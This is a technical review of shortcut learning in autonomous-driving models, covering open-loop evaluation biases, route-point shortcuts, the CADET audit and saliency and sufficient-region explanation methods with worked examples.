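Researchers often test planners in an open loop, where the planner receives recorded sensor data and the path it proposes never affects the recording. The score is the distance between the proposed path for the next few seconds and the one the human driver took. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), by a team at Baidu, showed that a planner can score well on this test without perception. The team's small network had no camera or laser input and used only the car's past path, its speed and similar data. Its average distance error was about 20 per cent lower than that of planners with perception, though those planners had fewer collisions.

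*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test without the past path, because a human driver had produced it and it could reveal the answer. The paper compared a network of this kind with UniAD and VAD, two leading end-to-end planners, and with a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed. The figures below are averages over predictions one, two and three seconds ahead. "Own motion" means that the planning stage receives data such as the car's speed and acceleration.

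| Planner | Cameras | Own motion | Distance error | Collisions | Paths crossing a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Network without cameras | no | yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | no | yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

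The network without cameras has the smallest distance error, and even the rule that never turns does better than both planners that have cameras but no motion data. Li and colleagues trace this to the nuScenes data, in which the car drives straight in 73.9 per cent of cases. The last column is a measure they introduced, and it reveals failures that the usual scores miss, because a planner can stay close to the human path on average and still leave the road in the minority of scenes with a bend.

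This comparison alone would show only that the test is too easy, so Li and colleagues also changed the inputs of a trained VAD planner. When they replaced the camera images with blank ones, its perception stage failed completely, but its planned paths hardly got worse. When they set the car's speed input to 100 metres per second, the planned paths became wildly impractical. No real car would report that speed, so the second result is better evidence of which input dominates the plan than of a likely accident.

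The shortcut is to continue the current motion whatever the scene contains. The car's own speed is not a spurious feature, as gulls are, because it is relevant to where the car should go next. Hiding it from the planner would therefore not be a satisfactory fix. Li and colleagues add that nuScenes would remain a doubtful test even without motion data.

Some newer planners are vision-language models, which take images or video and produce text, including an explanation of their decision. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained several small models of this type on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. They then hid either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a piece of background in the video from before the collision. People changed their decision mainly when the cause was hidden. One of the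 models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, changed its decision about equally often whichever of the three was hidden (45.7, 45.7 and 45.8 per cent of cases).

Part of this may be a reaction to the masking itself. Any blotted-out area makes a video look odd, and people can disregard that more easily than models can. Still, a model that relied mainly on the cause of the accident should have reacted more strongly to its removal. Oh and Lee also trained versions that first had to explain what would have prevented the accident. This made the models more cautious but not more selective. On videos of normal driving, the share of needless decisions to slow down or stop rose from 25 to 69 per cent for the same model.

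### Steering toward route points

In CARLA, a driving simulator, the planner receives its route as a series of target points in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) reports that planners trained by imitation stayed on their routes surprisingly well, although their training had not taught them to recover from steering errors. To find out why, the researchers trained two versions of one planner, TransFuser. The version that received target points completed 84 per cent of the route on average and never strayed from it. The version that received only commands such as "turn right" completed 56 per cent and strayed 0.86 times per kilometre.

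Jaeger and colleagues then forced the car out of its lane. The planned path bent toward the nearest target point, because the expert driver in the training data had always passed through these points. If the point is close, this brings the car back to the middle of the lane. If it lies beyond a bend, the car cuts the corner and enters the oncoming lane. In one such case, the planner's own map of the road was quite accurate, but the planning side barely used it, and the path ran off the road.

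The target points are a legitimate input because a car has to know where to go. They become a shortcut when the planner treats the direction of the next point as the direction of the road. This shortcut improved the planner's scores on the simulator's main measures, so someone looking only at those scores would have had no reason to remove it.

Part of the cause was that TransFuser averaged its features over the whole scene before planning, which discarded most of the information about where things were. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced this step with one that preserves positions, route completion rose from 84 to 93 per cent, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. These collisions fell further, to 0.10 per kilometre, when the training data also included views from a shifted and rotated camera, which taught the planner how to return to the lane.

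### CADET, an audit of a finished planner

In each study so far, the researchers already suspected a particular cue or kind of input. In *CADET*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a general check for planners that keep an internal list of detected objects. The check needs no retraining, unlike CausalVAD, an earlier method that retrains the planner to weaken its reliance on irrelevant cues.

The first step measures reliance. CADET removes one object from the list, runs the planning stage again and records how far the path moves:

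$$r_i=\lVert f(Q,e)-f_{\setminus i}(Q,e)\rVert$$

Here $Q$ is the list of objects, $e$ the car's own motion, $f$ the planned path, and $f_{\setminus i}$ the path planned without object $i$. Dividing by the largest $r$ in the frame gives an influence $I_i$ between 0 and 1.

High influence alone proves nothing, because a good planner should react strongly to the car in front. The second step therefore estimates whether the object could physically affect the car at all:

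$$\rho_i=c_i\cdot\max(\pi_i,\tau_i)\cdot\omega_i$$

The detector's confidence is $c_i$, and $\pi_i$ is how much the object, or its expected movement, overlaps the car's path. The term $\tau_i$ grows as the time to a possible collision shrinks, and $\omega_i$ gives extra weight to road users such as pedestrians. Guo and colleagues consider it essential that none of these terms comes from statistics about how people drove in the training data. If drivers slowed near a certain kind of building in every recorded city and in all weather, no comparison within the data could show that the building was irrelevant.

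The third step combines the two numbers:

$$\text{score}_i=I_i\,(1-\rho_i)\,(1+\lambda\sigma_i)$$

The last factor raises the score of objects whose influence varies with weather, time of day or type of road. The score excludes this factor when the audit covers single frames, as it did with real driving data. An object with $\rho$ of at least 0.6 automatically scores zero, and CADET flags objects that score above 0.5.

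Suppose the planner relies heavily on both a car ahead and a van parked behind a fence. The car is in the lane, with a weight of 1 and a detector confidence of 0.9, so its $\rho$ is 0.9 and CADET protects it. The van has a confidence of 0.8, an overlap of 0.05 and no collision course, so its $\rho$ is 0.04. If its influence is 0.9, its score is 0.9 × 0.96 ≈ 0.86, and CADET flags it. In the final step, masking, the system deletes flagged objects from the list and plans again during driving, without changing the planner itself.

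Guo and colleagues first tested CADET on 400 artificial scenes with a simple mock planner, which they had programmed to brake for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. CADET found 89 per cent of these planted cues, and 95 per cent of the objects it flagged were planted cues. Flagging objects by influence alone found 92 per cent of the planted cues, but only 34 per cent of the flagged objects were planted cues. The test somewhat favoured CADET because the planted cues usually stood beside the road, where the physical estimate treats objects as irrelevant.

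They then audited SparseDrive, a publicly available end-to-end planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes with 4,016 detected objects. Removing a physically relevant object changed the planned path by an average of 0.046 relative to the original path, while removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.005. The planner thus relied about nine times as much on each relevant object as on each irrelevant one. The total influence of each group also depends on how many objects it contains, so in a frame with nine times as many irrelevant objects as relevant ones, the two groups would have about equal influence.

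Guo and colleagues also report that the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the path by 0.048 on average, as much as a typical relevant object. This compares the largest value in one group with the average of another. A frame contained about 50 objects, so the largest of many small values could be high by chance, and a comparison with the most influential relevant object would have been fairer. The result still shows that SparseDrive sometimes reacted noticeably to things far from its path.

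Masking brought only a modest benefit. A stability index, which is higher when irrelevant objects affect the path less, rose from 0.887 to 0.896. Some rise was certain, because a deleted object can't affect the path. The distance error grew from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, although the abstract describes it as unchanged, and the collision rate rose from zero to 0.08 per cent. With masking, the planner also responded less to relevant objects, whose average influence fell from 0.047 to 0.033. The distance error is a poor measure of driving, so these figures don't show whether the car would have driven better or worse.

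### Whether physics can say what is irrelevant

CADET assumes that an object that cannot physically affect the car should not influence its decisions. This is reasonable for a building façade, but many things on a street matter because of what they indicate. A careful driver slows down beside a van parked at the kerb because a child may step out from behind it. Brake lights in the next lane can be the first sign of an obstacle further ahead. CADET could give both the van and the braking car a low $\rho$, and if the planner relied on them strongly, masking them would remove a sensible precaution.

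CADET can also miss reliance on irrelevant cues. It automatically assigns zero to relevant objects, so it does not examine why a planner reacts to the car in front. If the planner braked harder for red cars than for blue ones, the audit would not detect it. The estimate also uses the positions and speeds reported by the perception stage, so errors in those values affect the result. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this last weakness and say that no method can separate, with certainty, a cause from something that always occurs with it.

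CADET also covers only the objects on its list. If gulls overhead, a bright horizon or the tint of an old camera influenced the plan, CADET could neither flag nor delete them, because they would not appear as objects. Its physical estimate is therefore best used to choose which detected objects an engineer should look at first.

### Laboratory, simulator and road

Most of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers changed an image, a speed reading or a list of objects and observed the model's output. These experiments can establish that a model relies on a cue, but not what would happen next on a street, where other drivers react. The same limit applies to the tests of SparseDrive and VAD, which used recordings from real roads, because neither planner was driving the car.

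The CARLA and GTA V experiments go further because the planner controlled the car, and its errors led to collisions or wrong turns. Their weakness is that the traffic and images were artificial. CARLA's target points are also a convention of that simulator, and a commercial car may receive its route in another form. The tendency to follow an easy input probably carries over to real cars better than the particular cue does.

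None of these studies examines a crash in which a driving model was in control on a public road, so they don't show whether any official investigation has named a spurious cue as a cause. A report that a car failed to detect a pedestrian would not show whether a spurious cue was involved. The pedestrian may have been too dark, too far away, or of a kind missing from the training data, or the detector may have relied on the painted stripes of a crossing and missed a pedestrian who crossed elsewhere. An investigator could test this last explanation by adding stripes to the recorded frames and running the same software again. If the software then detected the pedestrian, the missing stripes had contributed to the failure.

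## How saliency maps are computed and what they show on a road scene

Attribution methods produce the scores that make up a saliency map. They work on the image itself rather than on a list of detected objects, so they can detect reliance on cues that CADET would miss, such as gulls overhead. Most estimate how the model's output would change if part of the image were different. They differ in how large a change they consider and what they replace the original pixels with.

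The invented gull classifier makes the differences easy to see, because its whole score fits on one line. Let $g$ be 1 if gulls are in the frame and 0 otherwise, and let $o$ be 1 if the lane looks blocked and 0 if it looks clear. Then

$$s=-0.05+5.14\,g-4.39\,o$$

The constant is the score of a clear lane without gulls. The other two numbers are the differences between the earlier contributions (+2.89 and −2.25 for the gulls, −2.20 and +2.20 for the road cue). In the dangerous frame, gulls fly over a real obstacle, so $g$ and $o$ are both 1, the score is about +0.69, and the classifier labels the frame "clear".

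### Plain gradients

The oldest of these methods treats the network as if it were linear near the image in question. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate the score $S_c$ for class $c$ around an image $I_0$ as

$$S_c(I)\approx w^{\top}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each colour value of each pixel. A single backward pass through the network produces all of them, using the same calculation as training but with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters. The map value of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is the largest weight among its colour channels $k$, ignoring the sign:

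$$M_{ij}=\max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

Ignoring the gradient's sign loses information that matters on a road. In the dangerous frame, the gradient is +5.14 for the gulls and −4.39 for the obstacle, so both appear about equally bright on the map. A developer who saw the bright patch on the obstacle might conclude that the classifier had handled it properly, even though the gulls had outweighed the obstacle.

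The gradient of a probability also shrinks as the probability approaches 0 or 1. If the developer explains the probability $p$ of "clear" instead of the score, the gradient for the gulls becomes $5.14\,p(1-p)$. It is 1.14 in the dangerous frame, where $p$ is 2/3, but only 0.03 in a frame with gulls and a clear lane, where $p$ is 99.4 per cent. Yet removing the gulls from that second frame would lower $p$ to 48.6 per cent. The gradient is small because it measures the effect of a tiny change, and making the gulls slightly fainter would hardly alter the output.

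### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with this fading by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline image $x'$, which stands for the absence of information, and changes it gradually into the real image $x$. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

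where $F$ is the model's output. The scores always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. Take the frame with gulls and a clear lane, and use the same scene without gulls as the baseline. Only the gulls differ, so they receive the entire rise in probability, about 51 percentage points. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5 per cent of the exact value, and they advise developers to check that the scores add up.

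The original argument for integrated gradients relies on axioms because experiments could not show whether a strange map came from the model, the attribution method or the altered images used for testing. One axiom requires that two networks with identical outputs for every input receive identical attributions. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique. They supply four new sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods. The axioms don't determine which baseline to use, and the baseline can change the map completely. The table compares the dangerous frame, which scores +0.69, with four baselines.

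| Baseline | Baseline score | Gulls contribute | Obstacle contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lane, no gulls | −0.05 | +5.14 | −4.39 |
| Blocked lane, no gulls | −4.45 | +5.14 | 0 |
| Clear lane, gulls | +5.09 | 0 | −4.39 |
| Average of the training frames | +0.19 | +2.70 | −2.20 |

Every row is correct, but each compares the frame with a different baseline. The top row shows why the frame scores higher than an ordinary empty road. In the third row, the baseline already contains gulls, so the map highlights nothing in the sky even though the model chose the label because of the gulls.

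For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline. The factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ is then zero for every black pixel, so those pixels score zero however the network uses them. A gull that appears as a black silhouette would score zero, and only the brighter sky around it could get a nonzero score. A black image also may not be neutral for a driving model, because it resembles an unlit road at night.

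### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network passes small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each position. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. If $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ the number of cells in it and $y^c$ the score for class $c$, then

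$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ measures how much the class score depends on the $k$-th pattern. The method adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. For the label "clear", the resulting map would ideally mark the gulls and leave out the obstacle, because the obstacle lowers the score for that label.

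The maps are coarse. A common type of network reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a grid seven cells wide, so each cell covers a 32-by-32-pixel square. One bright cell could contain a distant car, the tarmac under it and a strip of sky above it. *Grad-CAM* combines the map with pixel-level gradients to add finer detail. In its user studies, the combined maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

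### Occlusion

Instead of calculating gradients, a researcher can cover part of the image and run the model again. The score of a region $R$ is the drop in the output:

$$a_R=S(x)-S(x_{R\to\text{grey}})$$

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) tested whether a classifier identified objects or only their surroundings by moving a grey square across the picture and recording the probability of the correct class. Covering a Pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of that breed, and if the dog's ball remained visible, the label changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the top layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel, so a strong response inside a network does not prove influence on the output.

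In 2022, Kim and Joe, in *An XAI method for convolutional neural networks in self-driving cars*, applied a similar method to images of vehicles and traffic signs. They motivate it with a hypothetical network that labels a picture "straight road" because of the blue sky at the top. Their program blacks out one rectangle at a time and compares the network's last hidden layer before and after:

$$d_{nm}=\sum_k\big(V^k_O-V^k_{nm}\big)^2$$

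Here $V_O$ lists the values in that layer for the original image, and $V_{nm}$ lists them with rectangle $(n,m)$ blacked out. Kim and Joe chose the hidden layer because a final layer with only a few outputs may barely change when one rectangle is blacked out. But a squared difference doesn't show whether the values rose or fell, and some of the change in the hidden layer may not affect the decision.

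Covering one region at a time can also miss a cue that appears twice. Suppose the dangerous frame contains two flocks of gulls, and either is enough to set $g$ to 1. Covering either flock alone leaves the score at +0.69, so both get an attribution of zero.

### LIME and SHAP

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, hides many random combinations of regions and fits a simple substitute model, called a surrogate, to the results. The surrogate is usually linear. With $z_i=1$ if region $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, LIME looks for the weights $\beta$ that minimise

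$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(z)-\beta_0-\sum_i\beta_i z_i\Big)^2$$

The factor $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to altered copies that resemble the original, and $\beta_i$ is the attribution of region $i$. If hiding the sky removes the gulls and hiding the lane makes it look clear, LIME would recover +5.14 and −4.39 for the gull classifier, whose score is linear in the two cues. A deep network's score is not linear, so its attributions depend on how the program divides the image and which copies it samples. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the altered copies may all lie where the output is flat, in which case LIME misses an important feature just as plain gradients do.

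SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It adds the regions to a baseline in every possible order and averages the change that each region makes when it arrives. For $n$ regions forming the set $N$, with $v(S)$ as the output when only the regions in $S$ are present, the attribution of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big)$$

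The cues interact in the gull classifier's probability, so the effect of each depends on the order in which they are added. The starting point is a clear lane without gulls, where the probability of "clear" is 48.6 per cent. Adding the gulls raises it by 51 points if they are added before the obstacle and by 66 if they are added after. Their attribution is the average, 58 points. The obstacle lowers the probability by 33 or 47 points, depending on the order, or 40 on average. Shapley averaging also handles the two flocks better than covering them one at a time, because it assigns each flock +2.57, half of the gulls' effect on the score.

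The full calculation is impossible for raw pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! possible pixel orders, and each order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Programs therefore group pixels into regions and sample a limited number of orders. Many of the resulting images mix parts of the baseline with parts of the photograph and do not resemble anything in the training data.

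Integrated gradients and Shapley averaging can disagree even when both are calculated exactly. Suppose a planner drives at the lower of two speeds, 10 metres per second for the bend ahead and 30 for the gap to the next car. With a baseline of zero for both speeds, integrated gradients attribute all 10 to the bend, because the bend's speed is the lower one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley averaging attributes 5 to the bend and 5 to the gap. Sundararajan and colleagues give the same example in abstract form and consider the choice between such answers somewhat subjective.

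### When the output is a box or a steering angle

Each of these formulas explains a single output number. A classifier produces one number per label, but a detector returns a varying number of boxes, each with four coordinates and several class scores, so the developer has to choose which number to explain. Explaining a box's class score shows what made the detector report a pedestrian, while explaining its left coordinate shows what determined where the detector placed that edge.

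If the method hides parts of the image, the box may also move or vanish. One solution is to compare the original box $B$ with the best match among the new boxes $B_j$:

$$m=\max_j \text{IoU}(B,B_j)\,p_j$$

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and $p_j$ is the new box's score for the original class. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian on a crossing with a score of 0.9. After the painted stripes are covered, the best-matching box has an IoU of 0.8 with the original box and a score of 0.5. The value of $m$ falls from 0.9 to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the detection depended heavily on the stripes.

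A steering angle is a single number whose sign indicates left or right. On a straight road, the left lane line may push the output one way and the right line the other. If the model steers straight ahead for both the real image and the baseline, the attributions from any method that satisfies completeness add up to zero, however strongly the model depends on each line. Grad-CAM discards negative values, which would hide everything that steers the car in one direction, so a developer needs a separate map for each direction.

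A direct steering output also combines many reasons into one number. Zablocki and colleagues describe a model from 2018 that first predicted separate quantities, such as "red light" and "hazard stop", so its developers could draw a Grad-CAM map for each.

### PilotNet and the shifted pixels

NVIDIA's PilotNet set the pattern for saliency maps in driving research. The network turned a front-camera image into a steering command, expressed as one divided by the turning radius. To see what influenced the steering, Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network ... Steers a Car*, combined the feature maps of its five convolutional layers. They averaged the maps within each layer, enlarged the average from the top layer to the size of the layer below, multiplied the two and continued down to the image:

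$$M_5=\bar A_5,\qquad M_l=\bar A_l\cdot\text{enlarge}(M_{l+1})$$

A spot on the saliency map stays bright only if it was active in every layer of the network. The method was fast enough to run on the test car's computer. It marked lane lines and the lower edges of cars. On roads without lines, it marked parked cars or the grass verge. It also marked a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the researchers knew, was not in the training data.

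This calculation doesn't include the steering command, so a bright region in the map might have no effect on the three later layers' conversion of features into steering. Bojarski and colleagues therefore tested the maps. They selected everything above a brightness threshold in the map, widened the selection by 30 pixels and shifted those parts of the image sideways while the rest stayed in place. The steering output changed in proportion to the shift, by nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the remaining pixels had a much smaller effect.

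This is good evidence that the marked regions together controlled the steering, but it can't show that each of them did. If the map had marked a billboard along with the lane lines, both would have moved, and the lines alone could have produced the result. The 30-pixel margin adds uncertainty because the unmarked surroundings inside it move too.

### Kim and Canny's masked blobs

Also in 2017, Kim and Canny, in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested the marked regions one at a time. Their steering network contains an attention mechanism, a component that gives each part of the image a weight before the later layers use it. The mechanism divides the image into 200 cells and calculates

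$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

where $f_i$ is a learned relevance score for cell $i$. The weights add up to 1 and can be drawn as a heat map. Adding the mechanism did not noticeably reduce steering accuracy.

A high attention weight means only that information from a cell reaches the later layers. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. The network has to process the foliage to establish that it isn't a sign, but the foliage may then have no effect on the steering. To find the regions that do affect it, their program samples 500 points from the attention map, groups them into clusters, and blacks out each cluster in turn. It keeps only the clusters whose removal changes the steering prediction. The program discarded 62 per cent of the clusters on about seven hours of recordings from Comma.ai, and 58 per cent on an hour of highway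 driving from a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley.

Kim and Canny use "spurious" for the blobs they discard, which the map highlights but the steering does not depend on. Elsewhere in this report, a spurious feature is an irrelevant cue that does affect the output, so it would pass their test and stay in the cleaned map. The gulls, for example, would stay because blacking them out would change the invented classifier's label. The filter can also discard something useful. If either of two lane lines is enough to keep the car in its lane, removing just one may not change the steering, so the filter could discard both.

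### Attribution for planned paths in 2025 and 2026

Current end-to-end planners usually process images from several cameras and produce a path rather than a steering angle. *TuringPAI* (2026), a report from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, applies integrated gradients to a planner that uses seven cameras to predict the car's path for the next six seconds. XPeng used the resulting maps to check whether a version that compresses the camera data still depended on the same things as the full version. In a daytime left turn, the maps for both versions highlighted the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian near the crossing. The compressed version tended to respond less to sky, buildings and vegetation, although this varied between cameras.

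That is encouraging, but the comparison relies on visual inspection of selected scenes and includes no interventions like those of Bojarski and colleagues or Kim and Canny. In a night scene, both versions also responded weakly to the dark surroundings. If the baseline was a black image, the formula alone would explain part of that weak response.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, hide regions instead. Let $V$ be all the regions in six camera images, $\hat y$ the path planned from the full images and $\hat y(S)$ the path planned when only the regions in $S$ are visible. Their search favours sets with a high value of

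$$F(S)=-\lambda_1\lVert\hat y(S)-\hat y\rVert+\lambda_2\lVert\hat y(V\setminus S)-\hat y\rVert$$

The first term is best when the selected regions alone reproduce the path, and the second is large when removing those regions changes the path. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the two terms. Each region's attribution is the gain in $F$ when the search adds it to the set. A distance between paths measures only how much they differ, so the map cannot show whether a region made the car brake or turn.

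To save time, the search first ranks groups of neighbouring regions and then the regions within each group. This reduced the time per sample for the planner UniAD from 106 minutes with a full search to about 21 minutes. For the planner GenAD, the faster search took about 3 minutes. These times are practical for studying recorded drives but far too slow for live warnings in a moving car.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, use relevance propagation, which starts with the score of the chosen path and passes it backward through the network. Each layer divides the relevance it receives, $R_{\text{out}}$, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

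$$R_i=R_{\text{out}}\cdot\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Here $c_i$ is the contribution of input $i$, its value multiplied by its weight. Motzkus and Bernhard found no measurable gradient from the output to the rear camera in a planner called iPad. Removing that camera's images also left the internal features they were monitoring unchanged, so both checks indicated that the planner did not use it. They warn that in another planner, GTRS, the arrangement of the convolutional layers can produce high attribution in the centre of the image regardless of what is there.

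### What a bright patch of sky leaves open

A saliency map that marks the sky shows which region affected the output, but not which property of that region did. In the coastal frames, the same patch may contain bright sky, the sea horizon and gulls. The invented classifier is designed to use only the gulls, but a developer looking at a real network's map couldn't be sure which of these the network used.

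The relevant property may even be the absence of an object. When we compare a frame that has a clear lane and no gulls with a baseline that contains gulls, the sky contributes −5.14, and the map marks a patch of empty sky. Motzkus and Bernhard list other properties that a heat map represents badly, including hue, lighting and weather. In the talk *Explaining vision-based driving models*, Zablocki (2025) rates attribution methods as easy to compute but low in interpretability and not always faithful to the model.

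Comparing many frames can rule out some explanations. With the average training frame as the baseline, the sky contributes +2.70 to the gull classifier's output in every frame with gulls and −2.44 in every frame without them. If a developer compared frames with equally bright skies and still found this gap, brightness could not explain it. The horizon still could, unless it also matched across the frames.

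### The share of attribution inside an outline

To compare models, researchers often reduce each map to the share of positive attribution that falls inside the object's outline $O$:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\sum_{i\in O}\max(a_i,0)}{\sum_i\max(a_i,0)}$$

Sielemann and colleagues used a measure of this kind for their traffic signs. The result depends on the output being explained, the baseline and the treatment of negative values, so a comparison between two models means little unless all three are the same for both. In the dangerous gull frame, with a clear lane and no gulls as the baseline, the obstacle's share is zero because it counts against the label "clear". If the developer uses absolute values, its share becomes 4.39/(5.14 + 4.39), or 46 per cent. Adding gulls to the baseline then raises it to 100 per cent.

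Interpreting an object's share of the attribution also requires knowing its size. An object that covers 2 per cent of the image and receives 20 per cent of the attribution has ten times the share expected from its area, although most of the attribution lies elsewhere. Coarse methods such as Grad-CAM also spread attribution beyond the outline of a small object, which makes a distant car look less important to the model than it was.

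Attribution outside the object's outline can be legitimate. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf also receives attribution, and they accept that context may contribute to a prediction. In driving, a model can reasonably use context if it still predicts the right answer where the car will operate. For example, a grass verge is a reasonable steering cue on a road without lane lines. The label "clear" has no object to outline, so the developer would have to outline the lane ahead and the places from which something could enter it.

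One practical approach is to mark relevant context separately and report the shares of saliency that fall on the object, on that context and on everything else. Gulls high overhead would fall into the last group. Even when a high share falls inside the object's outline, the model may be relying on a spurious feature of the object itself, such as a car's colour.

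## Explanations by smallest regions, edited images and named concepts

A saliency map scores each region of an image by its influence on the model's output, but it doesn't show whether one region, such as a bright patch of sky, would be enough on its own to produce the label "clear". Some methods test this by hiding the rest of the image. Others edit the scene until the label changes. Still others pass a planner's decision through a layer of named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", so that a developer can read what the decision depended on.

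### The smallest region that keeps the label

Let $f(x)$ be the label a network gives to image $x$. Let $x_E$ be a copy in which only the pixels in the set $E$ keep their original values and all others take a masking value such as black or grey. The set $E$ explains the label if

$$f(x_E)=f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad f(x_{E'})\neq f(x)\ \text{ for every smaller set } E'\subsetneq E$$

The first condition makes the region sufficient, and the second excludes unnecessary pixels. Carter and colleagues used a similar idea to find traffic lights that a network could recognise from the sky in the image, but they required 90 per cent confidence. Here the region only has to keep the label the same, so a patch is enough even if that label scores only slightly higher than the next.

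In the dangerous frame of the invented gull classifier, gulls fly over a real obstacle. The patch of sky with the gulls meets both conditions. With everything else masked, the score is +5.09 if the classifier treats the hidden lane as clear and +0.69 if it treats the lane as blocked, so the label is "clear" either way. Masking the gulls too brings the score below zero. If the search returned this patch as the whole explanation, the developer would know that the classifier can label a road "clear" with no information about the road.

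An image with $n$ pixels has $2^n$ possible sets of pixels, far too many to check. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) uses a shortcut from software debugging, where a tool runs a program on many tests and ranks its lines by how often they ran in the tests that failed. The paper's tool, DeepCover, ranks pixels instead. It makes 2,000 copies of the image with randomly chosen pixels masked and records which copies keep the original label. DeepCover masks fewer pixels in the next copy if the last one lost the label and more if it kept the label, so both outcomes occur often.

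DeepCover can use any of four ranking formulas. The simplest, arranged so that a high score means an important pixel, is

$$\text{score}_i=K_i-L_i$$

where $K_i$ counts the copies that show pixel $i$ and keep the label, and $L_i$ counts those that show it and lose the label. Suppose the masks hide the gulls as a whole in half of the 2,000 copies and, independently, the lane in half. All 1,000 copies with gulls keep the label "clear" and the rest lose it, so the gulls score 1,000. Of the 1,000 copies that show the lane, 500 keep the label and 500 lose it, so the lane scores 0. DeepCover then starts from a fully masked image and restores pixels in order of rank until the original label returns. In this frame it would stop after the gulls.

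The result may include surplus pixels, because a pixel that DeepCover restored early can become unnecessary once others are visible. Sun and colleagues expect few of these. They also used DeepCover to find backdoors, which are patterns that an attacker has trained a network to associate with a chosen label. Apart from being deliberate, a backdoor works much like a harmful spurious feature.

### ReX and the rear tyre of a bus

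Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, replace the random masks with a guided search. Their tool, ReX, cuts the image into four random rectangles and runs the network on every combination of them. Each rectangle receives a degree of responsibility for the label:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|E_i|}$$

Here $E_i$ is the smallest combination that includes rectangle $i$, keeps the label and contains no unnecessary rectangles. A rectangle that is enough by itself has a responsibility of 1. If the network needs two rectangles together, each has 1/2, and a rectangle that belongs to no such combination has 0.

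ReX then cuts each responsible rectangle into four again. If a rectangle only works together with another, ReX keeps the other visible while dividing the first. It stops when the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four have equal responsibility. The first cut might run through the decisive object, so ReX repeats the process from 20 different random cuts and averages the results. It finishes as DeepCover does, by restoring pixels in order of rank.

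One test photograph shows a bus with a person standing in front of its middle. ResNet50, a standard image network, needed only the area around the rear tyre to label the picture "bus". The front tyre was enough only with a sliver of the rear one. ReX found both regions, because this definition allows an image to have several explanations. A search for sufficient regions can therefore return each of two flocks of gulls as an explanation, while covering one flock at a time would miss both.

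ReX's regions covered on average 3 to 4 per cent of the image for ResNet50 and 14 to 22 per cent for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Chockler and colleagues also restored pixels in the order in which other methods ranked them. On ImageNet pictures with ResNet50, recovering the label took 4.9 per cent of the image with Grad-CAM's ranking and 41 per cent with that of integrated gradients, compared with 3.3 per cent for ReX. With the transformer, it took 63 per cent for Grad-CAM and 17 per cent for ReX. The brightest pixels of a heat map can therefore be a poor guide to which pixels are enough to produce the label, at least when a method designed for convolutional networks is applied to another type.

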